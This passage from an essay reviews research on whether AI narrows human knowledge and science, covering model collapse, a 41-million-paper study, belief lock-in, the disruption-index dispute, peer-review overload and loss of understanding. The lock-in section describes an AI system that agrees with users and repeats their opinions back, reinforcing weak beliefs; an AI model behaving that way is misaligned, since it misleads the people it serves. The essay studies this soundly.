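### Why a society is not a training set

The reassuring results don't apply directly to societies. A developer can put the original data back into the next training run whether or not anyone finds it interesting, but a society's old books are useful only if somebody thinks they are worth reading. Peterson counts knowledge as lost in practice if everyone considers it too much trouble to look up.

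Facts also change, and keeping old data doesn't help models learn the new ones. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained language models on a fictional world of 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Each new model learned from a mixture of fresh text and the previous model's output. In one version, 30% of the text was fresh, each model built directly on its predecessor, and 40% of the people moved between generations. The later models gave the right city for 28% of people and an outdated one for 21%. Models that learned only from fresh text gave an outdated city for at most 3%.

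Most research on model collapse assumes that there will be a supply of fresh data. Le points out that people write this data, and that they may stop finding things out if they can ask AI instead. In Le's mathematical model, people either make the effort to find out a fact for themselves or ask an AI system, which takes no effort. The AI then learns from what both groups write.

Suppose finding something out takes effort equal to 30% of the value of a right answer. The AI's accuracy then settles at 70%. If it were more accurate, more people would rely on it, fewer would supply fresh facts, and its accuracy would fall. If it were less accurate, people would go back to finding things out themselves. When 5% of facts change between one AI model and the next, and people write all the text, about 12% of them must still find things out for themselves. The average person is then no better off than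 before the AI existed.

This outcome is disappointing but much milder than the knowledge trap described by Acemoglu and colleagues, who hold the accuracy of AI advice constant. In Le's model, the AI's mistakes lead people to start learning again.

The outcome also improves under more realistic assumptions. If some people find learning harder than others, those who find it hardest gain from the AI. And if users can check an answer with a sixth of the effort it takes to find it out, the average payoff rises from 70% to 93% of the value of a right answer. A link to a reliable source might make checking that easy. Le has not tested this part of the theory on real people. It also assumes that AI only repeats what people write, so it doesn't apply to an AI system that can produce new knowledge by running an experiment or checking a proof.

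Some evidence suggests that the mixture of human and AI writing is changing. In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) fitted a model of a shared archive to Wikipedia's growth before and after ChatGPT. They estimated that additions by AI rose while human contributions fell, but these estimates don't show whether the articles got worse. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which people and AI improve together if people keep thinking for themselves and decline together if people hand over too much of their thinking to AI. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to think about the problem and have not tested it against data.

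### Evidence from 41 million papers

The best evidence on narrowing in science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026), the source of the correlations in the first section. The study analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

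They first had to work out which papers used AI. They trained a language model on papers from AI journals and conferences until it could recognise AI research from a title and abstract, then ran it on the whole collection. On a sample that experts had labelled by hand, the model scored 0.875 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

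Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to become research project leaders, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't. Scientists who used AI also worked in smaller teams, mostly because those teams had fewer junior members, about two instead of nearly three. This could affect how future scientists are trained, if AI is doing work that beginners used to learn from.

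To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that represents each paper's title and abstract as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together. In each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random and measured the distance from each group's centre to its most distant paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. It was shorter in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

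Hao and colleagues measured a distance and did not count topics, although they write that AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". They compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, rather than science before and after AI. Over 99% of the papers did not use AI, and these may have covered as wide a range of topics as ever. The finding is evidence that research using AI is narrower than other research, but only indirect evidence that science as a whole is narrowing.

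Hao and colleagues also looked at pairs of papers that cite the same earlier paper, and measured how often the later paper in the pair cites the other. This was 22% less common among papers citing AI research. They describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on the same popular finding but pay little attention to each other, and sometimes repeat each other's work.

However, the papers that cite a given piece of AI research cover a range about 3.5% wider than those that cite a conventional paper, so AI papers do not seem to lead to narrower follow-up work. AI papers are themselves more concentrated, and Hao and colleagues think this is because of data. Scientists adopted AI more in topics with more available data, while a topic's early impact and funding had little to do with adoption. A researcher with a million labelled photographs of skin cancer can train an AI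 system on them, but someone studying how life began has very little to train one on. Peterson compares this sort of behaviour to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence about AI today. It is observational, and Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect, although the personal advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. The range of research might also look narrower than it is, because papers that use the same method share some vocabulary, which could place them closer together in the abstract space even if their subjects are quite different. Papers that all used electron microscopes might look narrow for the same reason.

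Most of the AI in the study is also fairly old. Common methods include data classification and image-recognition networks, and the study describes its analysis of the period since ChatGPT as preliminary. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. A scientist who asked a chatbot for a research idea but didn't mention AI in the title or abstract would normally be counted as not having used it. The study therefore can't show much about whether chatbots steer scientists towards the same questions, which is closer to what Peterson had in mind.

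### Whether a contraction of 4.63% could matter

If the gap is real, AI causes it, and every scientist adopts AI, the range of science would shrink by roughly 5% on this measure. That would be unfortunate but very far from a catastrophe, especially if scientists made faster progress on the remaining topics. Hao and colleagues note that more overlap could help scientists replicate results and turn them into reliable solutions.

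Narrowing supports premise 5 only if it continues. The study contains no evidence of a continuing decline, such as a loss of 4.63% every year, which would halve the range in about 15 years. In Peterson's simulation, the loss compounds only because each generation mistakes a reduced range for the full one. Scientists who choose a topic because it has plenty of data usually know that other topics exist, and could return to them if funders paid for the work.

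Even a small narrowing of research might do harm if it removed the wrong topics. Suppose a dozen specialists study an obscure family of animal viruses with little data. Their best students move to cancer research, where AI gets quick results, and nobody replaces the specialists when they retire. The change would not show up in any measure of the breadth of biology. But if one of those viruses began to spread among people, doctors would know much less about it than they could have. Such narrowing is a risk factor, and its importance depends much more on which topics disappear than on how many. Governments could guard against it fairly cheaply by continuing to pay a few people to study unfashionable dangers.

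### Whether beliefs lock in

Narrowing could also affect what the public believes. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worry about a feedback loop in which AI learns opinions from people, repeats them back and then learns from people it has already influenced. They think this loop could leave a whole population stuck with a false belief.

The problem in their model is double counting. Suppose a woman thinks, on weak evidence, that a new road will ease the traffic in her town. The AI learns this opinion from her and others like her. When she asks the AI about the road, it agrees with her. She takes this as independent support and becomes more confident, and the AI then learns from her increased confidence. Everyone keeps receiving new evidence about the road, but the influence of the recycled opinion can grow faster than the evidence accumulates.

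Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, the group goes wrong if both weights are just over 0.1. But an AI system with many users would probably give each of them less weight than that. If it averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, so people would get stuck only if they trusted the AI more than themselves. This condition is much harder to meet, though some people do trust AI that much.

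Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 AI agents standing in for people. The agents started with varied opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that appeared to be an expert but only summarised the agents' own views. On all four topics, which included whether a falling population is good for the young, the group ended up close to one extreme. This shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. It is weak evidence about people, though, because the experimenters told the agents to consult the authority and update their views, and gave them no new evidence about the topics.

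The real-world results are mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and two families of OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They measured the variety of concepts in what users wrote, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Across all subjects, variety fell in both groups.

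They then looked at the dates on which the site switched to a new version of a model. If AI learns from users and passes their opinions back, variety might start falling faster after each switch. On their main measure, it did at all three dates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures showed a loss of variety, but only two of the losses were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, since someone who starts using it only for tax questions may hold as many unusual opinions as before.

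### Whether different AI systems converge

If different AI systems favoured different ideas, their users as a group might lose very little variety. In the bell curve example, half of the population could use an assistant centred one unit to the left of the middle, while the other half uses one centred one unit to the right. Each assistant leaves out everything more than one unit from its own centre, so each has a spread of only 0.54, but their combined spread is 1.14, slightly wider than the original. As long as the two groups talk to each other, society keeps its range of ideas even though each user hears a narrower range from their assistant.

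It therefore matters whether AI systems share the same centre, and there are some reasons to think they might. Qiu and colleagues note that developers mostly train a model to please all its users at once, which pulls it towards popular answers. Personalised models would counteract this, but might leave each user in an echo chamber of one. Schaeffer and colleagues are sceptical about model collapse, but still treat a loss of diversity in AI output as a real problem that is "happening now".

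Similar answers can also reach people who never use AI. *RAG Collapse* (2026) examines AI systems that look up documents before they answer, and finds that their answers collapse when they wrote the documents themselves. In its example, a journalist asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films ever made and then writes an article in their own words. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, even though its substance came from the AI. Other AI systems may later find the article and treat it as a human opinion. Journalists already copied one another and relied on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

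*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds a political worry. People judge a topic's importance partly by how often they hear about it, so if a few AI systems answer most of the public's questions, the companies that own them gain some control over the political agenda. They could have this influence even if every answer were accurate.

Developers could do much to keep AI output varied, but the obvious methods have drawbacks. Many developers filter AI-written text before training new models on it, and Le's experiments suggest that the choice of filter matters a lot. When Le kept the half of a model's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, only 5% of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. In another experiment, a filter that favoured unusual words preserved more of them, but it also preserved the errors around them, because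 rare ideas and mistakes can both look improbable. A filter could keep the rare ideas and discard the mistakes if it tested for accuracy, but a person or a machine would have to check each claim against the facts.

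## Whether more papers overwhelm the checking of science

Scientists check much of each other's work through peer review, in which journals and conferences ask a few researchers to read each paper before accepting it. Reviewers are short of time, and AI has made papers much quicker to write. Narayanan and Kapoor think this could slow scientific progress. They compare using AI to produce research faster to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

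The gap between scientific production and progress has been called the production-progress paradox. The number of researchers has grown even faster than the number of papers, and research spending in the seven biggest-spending countries quadrupled between 2000 and 2021, yet measures of progress are flat or falling. AI will probably slow science further if the cause is that science produces too many papers, but it might be exactly what science needs if the cause is that the remaining problems are hard.

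### Whether progress has really slowed

Some of the best evidence comes from an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). It measures research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the number of researchers. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

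That figure mostly reflects growth in research effort, which rose by a factor of 23, while growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by a little under half. The measure also treats an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so going from one million transistors on a chip to two million counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000. *Draft for comment*, an essay on this research, accepts that ideas get harder to find but points out that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. Chip density kept growing by about 35% a year because companies kept hiring researchers. If AI can do the work of many researchers, these findings are a reason to want more of that work.

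Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that the number of different phrases in paper titles stopped growing in the early 2000s, and a survey in which scientists rated older Nobel-winning discoveries about as highly as more recent ones. The survey shows that the best work has not become more impressive despite the extra money. It can't show whether there is more good work, because the number of Nobel Prizes hardly changes from year to year.

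### The dispute over disruption

The most famous evidence is a 2023 study in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which found that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. Their index depends on what later authors cite. If later authors cite a paper but ignore the older work in its reference list, the paper seems to have replaced that work and counts as disruptive. If they cite both, it counts as building on what came before. The index is

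CD = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but nothing in its reference list, N_B is the number that cite both the paper and something in the list, and N_R is the number that cite something in the list but not the paper. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose eight later papers cite only a new paper on batteries, two cite it along with its references, and ten cite only its references. The score is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. If authors start citing more background, so that 50 papers instead of ten cite only the references, the score drops to 0.1, although the battery paper is just as original.

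Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this has happened throughout science. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. They object to comparing the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which scores 0.96, with the 2001 paper on the human genome, which scores −0.017, because the first cites 6 earlier works and the second 452. After adjusting for such differences, they find that disruptiveness rose between 2005 and 2015, but by too little to matter.

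A second objection concerns papers with no references. The index gives any such paper the maximum score of 1 once it is cited. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with a score of 1 from one of the study's graphs, although the main analysis still included them. Without these papers, the decline almost disappears. They also looked up 100 papers that a database listed as having no references and found that 93 had some. Older records contain more of these mistakes, so science could seem to become less disruptive because record-keeping improved.

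*Nature* published this criticism in August 2026 together with a reply. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) point out that the 100 papers came from a free database, and that their main source, Web of Science, contained 48 of them and had correct references for 45. The free database also included much that was not research, such as 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Some real papers cite nothing because they open up a new subject. When Park and colleagues ran the critics' statistical model, disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

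The two sides' results are less contradictory than they sound. Most of the original decline could disappear and the rest could still be statistically significant, especially with 22 million papers. In the title of their *Nature* article, the critics claim only that errors "can partially drive" the decline, which is milder than the title of their 2024 version. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies and reports that most found a decline, including some that did not use citations. However, Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this review, and studies that share a flawed index are not independent confirmation. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* concludes that the matter is unsettled, which seems right.

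Even if average disruptiveness did fall, discovery may not have slowed. If a field publishes 50 disruptive papers a year among 1,000 and later publishes 50 among 10,000, the share falls by 90% while the number of breakthroughs stays the same. The index also misses some breakthroughs, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that it doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive. The disputed decline ends in 2010, long before chatbots, so it can't show how AI has affected science, though it can support a theory about the effect of too many papers.

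### From cheap papers to neglected ideas

That theory starts from the limit on how many papers a scientist can read in a year. If too many papers drive readers back to famous work, an unfamiliar idea has less chance of finding an audience, and adding a small result to a well-known line of research becomes safer. Universities make this worse by counting papers, because someone who spends five years on a risky idea may have only one to show for it. AI would strengthen this process by making papers easier to write.

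Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested the theory on 1.8 billion citations. They compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, a single grain can sometimes set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far. Similarly, a new idea may need time to gather attention before many others arrive.

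Citations are more concentrated on famous papers in larger fields. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, and the share of the least-cited half fell from 44% to a little over 20%. The ranking of the top papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Across all fields, the correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's is about 0.25 when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000.

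Chu and Evans found that a field's size mattered even after they allowed for time, but they could not rule out other causes. Two of their six results also use the disputed disruption index. The concentration of citations doesn't depend on that index, but it can have harmless causes. Researchers who have found a reliable method will keep citing it, and a large field may contain many small communities where new ideas spread well.

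The main rival explanation is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can at best explain slowdowns within particular fields. People have often declared a science finished shortly before a revolution, as in physics in the 1890s, and new fields such as genetics and computer science bring new easy problems. These are good reasons to doubt that science is nearly complete, but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen across the whole economy, even with new industries included. New fields have therefore not fully compensated, at least for the discoveries that matter to economic growth. Both explanations are probably partly true, and AI would help with the growing difficulty of discovery while aggravating the overload of papers.

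Direct evidence so far suggests that AI does not push scientists towards famous papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how people reached papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, Bing users opened books 26% more often compared with Google users, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Scientists who started writing with AI also cited work that was about four months younger and no more famous than before.

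These effects are small, and Bing's 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about the research assistants of 2026. The effects are still evidence against the claim that AI search directs everyone to the same few classic papers. But AI could crowd out new ideas by adding papers faster than it improves search.

### Errors that reviewers rarely see

Crowding would matter less if the extra papers were correct, but the machine-learning errors that Narayanan and Kapoor collected from 30 fields suggest that many are not. Their letter to two US senators' offices, *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (Princeton University, 2025), describes the common mistake of exposing a model to the test data during training, which is like giving students the exam questions in advance. Such a model might seem to detect a disease with 95% accuracy but do much worse on new patients.

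In many of the fields where reviewers have checked AI-based research, most of the papers they examined had errors. People who look for a particular mistake tend to look where they expect to find it, so this doesn't show that most AI-based research is wrong. But the errors can make a whole line of work useless. One review found that none of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI had produced a tool fit for clinical use.

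Peer review misses such errors partly because reviewers don't normally examine the code, and often couldn't if they tried. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of about 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data, which found that 93% did not. Simple software can cause these problems too. In a 2016 study, about a fifth of genetics papers contained errors caused by Excel, which turns the name of the gene Septin 2 into the second of September.

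### Output since chatbots

Kusumegi and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much AI has increased output. They analysed 2.1 million papers posted on three websites between January 2018 and June 2024, and used word patterns in the abstracts to work out when each scientist began writing with AI. Scientists who had begun went on to post more papers than similar scientists who had not: 36% more on arXiv, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law.

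The gap is much smaller than the threefold one Hao and colleagues found between scientists who used AI in their research and those who did not, partly because this study follows the same people over time. The study may still overstate the effect, because a scientist having a productive year posts more papers and so has more chances to trigger the AI detector. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this sort of problem and don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

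Some of the increase is clearly good, because good scientists should not have to spend weeks on English grammar. The gains were largest for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43% to 89% across the three sites, compared with 24% to 46% for scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is probably because AI saves the first group so much work when they write in English.

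But the same help makes bad papers harder to spot. Before AI, complex writing was a rough sign of careful work, and papers written that way were more likely to get through peer review. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written with AI, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers who can no longer use the prose to judge a paper may rely more on the author's university or reputation, which would take away some of what AI has given the chemist in Seoul.

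Submissions have grown much faster since that study ended. AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 meeting. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling of the monthly figure took eight years. The number of papers in arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (闻乐, 2026), so the increase includes research about AI as well as research written with it.

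Some authors evidently do not read what they submit. The Next Web describes a study in *The Lancet* that checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that don't exist. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, though more than 99% of papers still had none. arXiv can suspend authors for a year if their papers contain invented references or instructions that a chatbot left in the text (CERN Courier, 2026). This rule deals with carelessness and would not stop a polished paper with a false conclusion.

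In October 2026, arXiv went further and limited everyone to two submissions a month, counting those it rejects. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,000 new papers in October, slightly more than in September, though one month is too little to judge the policy.

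### When bad papers multiply

A simple calculation shows how a large increase in papers can affect peer review. Suppose a field receives 100 sound papers and 900 unsound ones each year, and its reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones. They accept 80 sound papers and 90 unsound ones, so 47% of what the field publishes is sound. The table shows how this share changes if AI triples the number of unsound papers, and what might raise or lower it. All the numbers are made up.

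| Situation | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Three times as many unsound papers | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| The same, but reviewers accept only 3% of unsound papers | 80 | 81 | 50% |
| The same, but hurried reviewers accept 70% of sound and 15% of unsound papers | 70 | 405 | 15% |
| Three times as many papers of both kinds | 240 | 270 | 47% |

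In the second row, reviewers are as good as before, but the literature becomes half as reliable. A scientist who has time to study 20 published papers would find nine or ten sound ones before the increase in papers and four or five after it. The sound papers still exist, but finding them takes twice as much reading.

To prevent this, the share of unsound papers that reviewers accept has to fall as fast as the number of unsound papers rises. Without help for reviewers, that share is more likely to rise, because they will have less time for each paper. Submissions in the example grow from 1,000 to 2,800, so reviewers with the same total hours can give each paper only about a third as much time. The fourth row shows how much damage could result if reviewers became modestly less careful.

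The last row is the optimistic case, in which AI helps good scientists as much as bad ones, so the literature stays as reliable as before and contains three times as many sound results. Nobody has measured how much of the recent growth is sound. The findings on complex writing suggest that much of it is not, but they come from before mid-2024, when AI was much worse at research.

By the same calculation, a limit like arXiv's lowers the share of unsound papers only if people who submit three or more papers a month tend to submit worse ones. If it stops sound and unsound papers in the same proportion, it gives moderators more time but leaves that share unchanged.

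### Whether AI can check as fast as it writes

AI could also do some of the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to look for mistakes in published papers. Such tools can work in any field, because every paper contains references, numbers and claims that should agree with one another. Invented references are easy to detect because a program can look each one up.

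A reviewer that catches errors also has to avoid rejecting good work. Suppose an AI reviewer cuts the share of unsound papers that pass from 10% to 3%, but rejects so many papers with unusual methods that only 40% of sound papers pass instead of 80%. In the flooded field, 33% of published papers would then be sound, but the field would lose half of the good results it would otherwise have published. The rejected papers might well include the most original ones.

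An AI reviewer must also make different mistakes from the people and programs it checks. If the 350 papers accepted in the second row of the table went through a second check that was as good as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 64 sound papers and 27 unsound ones would remain, so 70% would be sound. If the second check made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would accept all 350. An AI reviewer built on the same model that wrote a paper might be closer to the second case. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could check methods and claims, but consider their overall effect on science very uncertain.

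AI agents can rerun a paper's analysis as well as read its text. They can do this in fields where research consists largely of data and code, such as economics, genomics and machine learning, if researchers share both. Narayanan and Kapoor have helped build tests for such agents. Journals could make these agents far more useful by refusing to publish papers whose analysis nobody else can rerun from the shared code and data.

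The dispute over disruptive science shows the limits of such a check. An agent might well have found the plotting bug in an afternoon, but it could not have settled whether a paper with no recorded references is a data error or a breakthrough, or which database is better. Researchers would still have to argue about those questions. To compare the databases, an agent would also have needed access to Web of Science, which is not open to everyone.

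Journals can be slow to publish criticism even after someone has found a problem. The critics submitted their comment to *Nature* in 2023 and waited almost three years for it to appear, according to VUB, their university in Brussels. By contrast, volunteers fixed the bug in the plotting software within a few months. While the critics waited, other researchers cited the original study more than 1,000 times, and governments used it in policy documents. AI that finds errors a hundred times faster would not have shortened the wait much, because the critics had already found the problem. This is a reason to take premise 4 seriously, although a journal could fix the delay fairly easily by publishing criticism sooner.

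Mathematics has the best protection. Authors can write a proof in a language that lets a computer check every step and reject any proof with a gap, however well it reads. If every paper in the example came with such a proof, the number of bad submissions would hardly matter, since almost none would pass. Somebody still has to confirm that the computer checked the same statement the paper claims to prove, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof. The method also suits parts of computer science, such as proofs that an algorithm always gives the right answer.

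Nothing comparable exists for most of biology and medicine. A program can detect impossible averages in a paper, but it can't check whether the mice were really given the drug. Someone has to repeat the experiment, which may take months, or years for a trial in patients. AI can write a plausible report of such an experiment in minutes, so papers in these fields are the most likely to be written faster than they can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor advised the senators to spend money on replication and quality control instead of encouraging scientists to adopt AI faster. That advice is especially good for research on infectious disease, where doctors may have to act on a new result before anyone can repeat the experiment.

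## Whether science still needs human understanding

People can trust a result without understanding it, as most do with a weather forecast. So even if AI learned to check research as fast as it writes it, scientists might still understand less and less of what they rely on. Premise 3, that AI does not supply what is lost, depends largely on whether this loss of understanding would slow science down. It would if discovery requires human understanding, but if AI can discover things by itself, science could speed up while people understand less of it.

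Narayanan and Kapoor take the first view. They describe solving problems and writing papers as a ritual whose real value is the human understanding it produces, "without which there can be no scientific progress". Using AI to skip this work, they say, is like using a forklift at the gym, which lifts heavier weights but makes nobody stronger.

### Prediction without explanation

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the Earth-centred model of the universe. Astronomers added small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths, which made the model's predictions so good that many planetariums still use it. The Sun-centred model was about equally accurate, so comparing predictions could not show which model was right. Narayanan and Kapoor say the Sun-centred model won because it explained the motions much more simply. Most AI models in science aim at accurate prediction, and they fear that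 such models will help scientists keep patching wrong theories.

They also cite an experiment by Vafa and others, who trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits. The model predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity. A person who knows the law can use it to answer new kinds of questions, such as how fast a rocket must go to leave the Earth, but a model that has only learned to continue orbits can't.

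The history supports their argument less than they suggest. Copernicus's Sun-centred model also used epicycles. Kepler later replaced the circles with ellipses and predicted the planets' positions much better than anyone before, so accuracy did eventually help the better theory. AI can also do more than predict. Agrawal and colleagues mention symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits the data and that scientists can read and test. The epicycles are a good warning about one way of using AI, but they don't show that AI is unable to find better theories.

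Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some fields need understanding more than others. Understanding is itself the goal in pure mathematics, while a better weather forecast saves lives even if nobody can explain it. Most fields lie somewhere in between. They think scientists in those fields who stopped understanding their results might also lose the ability to train successors and to think of new problems.

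### How mathematicians abandoned a field

They take their evidence on mathematics from William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston describes his early work on foliations, roughly, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. The subject was popular, and he quickly proved several of its most important theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Students stopped studying foliations, and by the 1990s few people understood the subject as well as experts had two decades earlier.

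Thurston thought there were still interesting questions about foliations, but two things discouraged mathematicians from pursuing them. The papers were very hard to read because they relied on background knowledge that most readers lacked. Mathematicians also build careers by proving theorems, and Thurston had left few famous ones for anyone else. He had assumed that people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have something left to prove.

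Thurston later took the opposite approach with three-dimensional spaces. The notes for his graduate course went to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He focused on explaining ways of thinking and was slow to publish proofs, which left room for others to find their own, and the field flourished. He also predicted that proving its central conjecture would need a different approach from the one that had worked for special cases, and Grigori Perelman found such a proof about ten years later.

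This is one person's memory of two fields, which may have differed in other ways. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was also defending his reputation. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that Thurston had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but suspected that his analysis applied better to other sciences, which have less effective ways of making results reliable.

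An AI system that proved hundreds of theorems in a style nobody could follow might drive mathematicians out of many fields, as Thurston drove them out of foliations. Bhattacharya argues this in *The Spectator*, saying that prestige comes from being first, so few people will look for a more illuminating proof of something AI has already proved. Thurston thought the exodus from foliations had slowed progress in neighbouring areas because the people who left were no longer contributing ideas, but AI might contribute those ideas instead. The foliations case therefore gives good reason to fear that people will stop understanding a field, but much weaker reason to fear that the field will stop advancing.

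### Why scientists might not notice

People who give up a subject know they have done so, but Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry about scientists who believe they understand something when they don't.

Their argument starts with the reasons scientists find AI attractive. Some hope for an "Oracle" that reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, or a "Surrogate" that replaces data that are expensive to collect, for example by simulating survey respondents. Others want a "Quant" that analyses data too complex for humans, or an "Arbiter" that reviews papers. In each role, they hope AI will make science faster and more objective.

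These hopes encourage scientists to trust AI. No scientist can know everything, so they all rely on colleagues, and AI may come to seem like an especially good one. In experiments, people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective or difficult, or when they had a lot of work to do. Scientific research often meets all three conditions.

People also tend to mistake knowledge they have access to for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said that they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. Searching the internet for explanations has a similar effect. A biologist whose AI model predicts with 97% accuracy which cells will become cancerous might feel that they know why cells become cancerous. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth.

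They then extend the argument from individuals to whole fields. Scientists tend to ask the questions that suit their tools. When social scientists moved studies online, they relied more on questionnaires and less on observing behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put on a website. If AI works best on questions with plenty of numerical data, scientists may concentrate on those and come to think they are the only ones. Scientists may also treat AI as neutral when its answers reflect the outlook of its developers and training data, and so see less need for colleagues with different backgrounds, who might notice what the others miss.

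Messeri and Crockett compare science in which every laboratory uses the same method to a farm that grows only one crop. The farm is efficient, but a single disease can destroy the whole harvest. Similarly, if the laboratories share a method, a flaw in that method can cause the same error in all of them, and nobody is working differently enough to notice.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. An ordinary person's false confidence about a phenomenon they have just heard of may be a poor guide to how experts think about their own subject. The later steps also depend on narrowing, and the evidence for that is modest so far. But the argument doesn't rely on AI making mistakes. Messeri and Crockett expect the illusions to persist as AI improves, and perhaps to get worse, because people will trust a more convincing assistant more. Better AI therefore weakens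 their argument less than it weakens the one about epicycles.

### Major discoveries by AI

Steven Byrnes objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed the language models of 2025 rather than the far more capable systems that AI leaders expect. He granted that people could dispute whether and when such systems would arrive. But if AI could do the research itself, a decline in human ability need not slow discovery, just as engineering did not slow when engineers stopped doing long division by hand.

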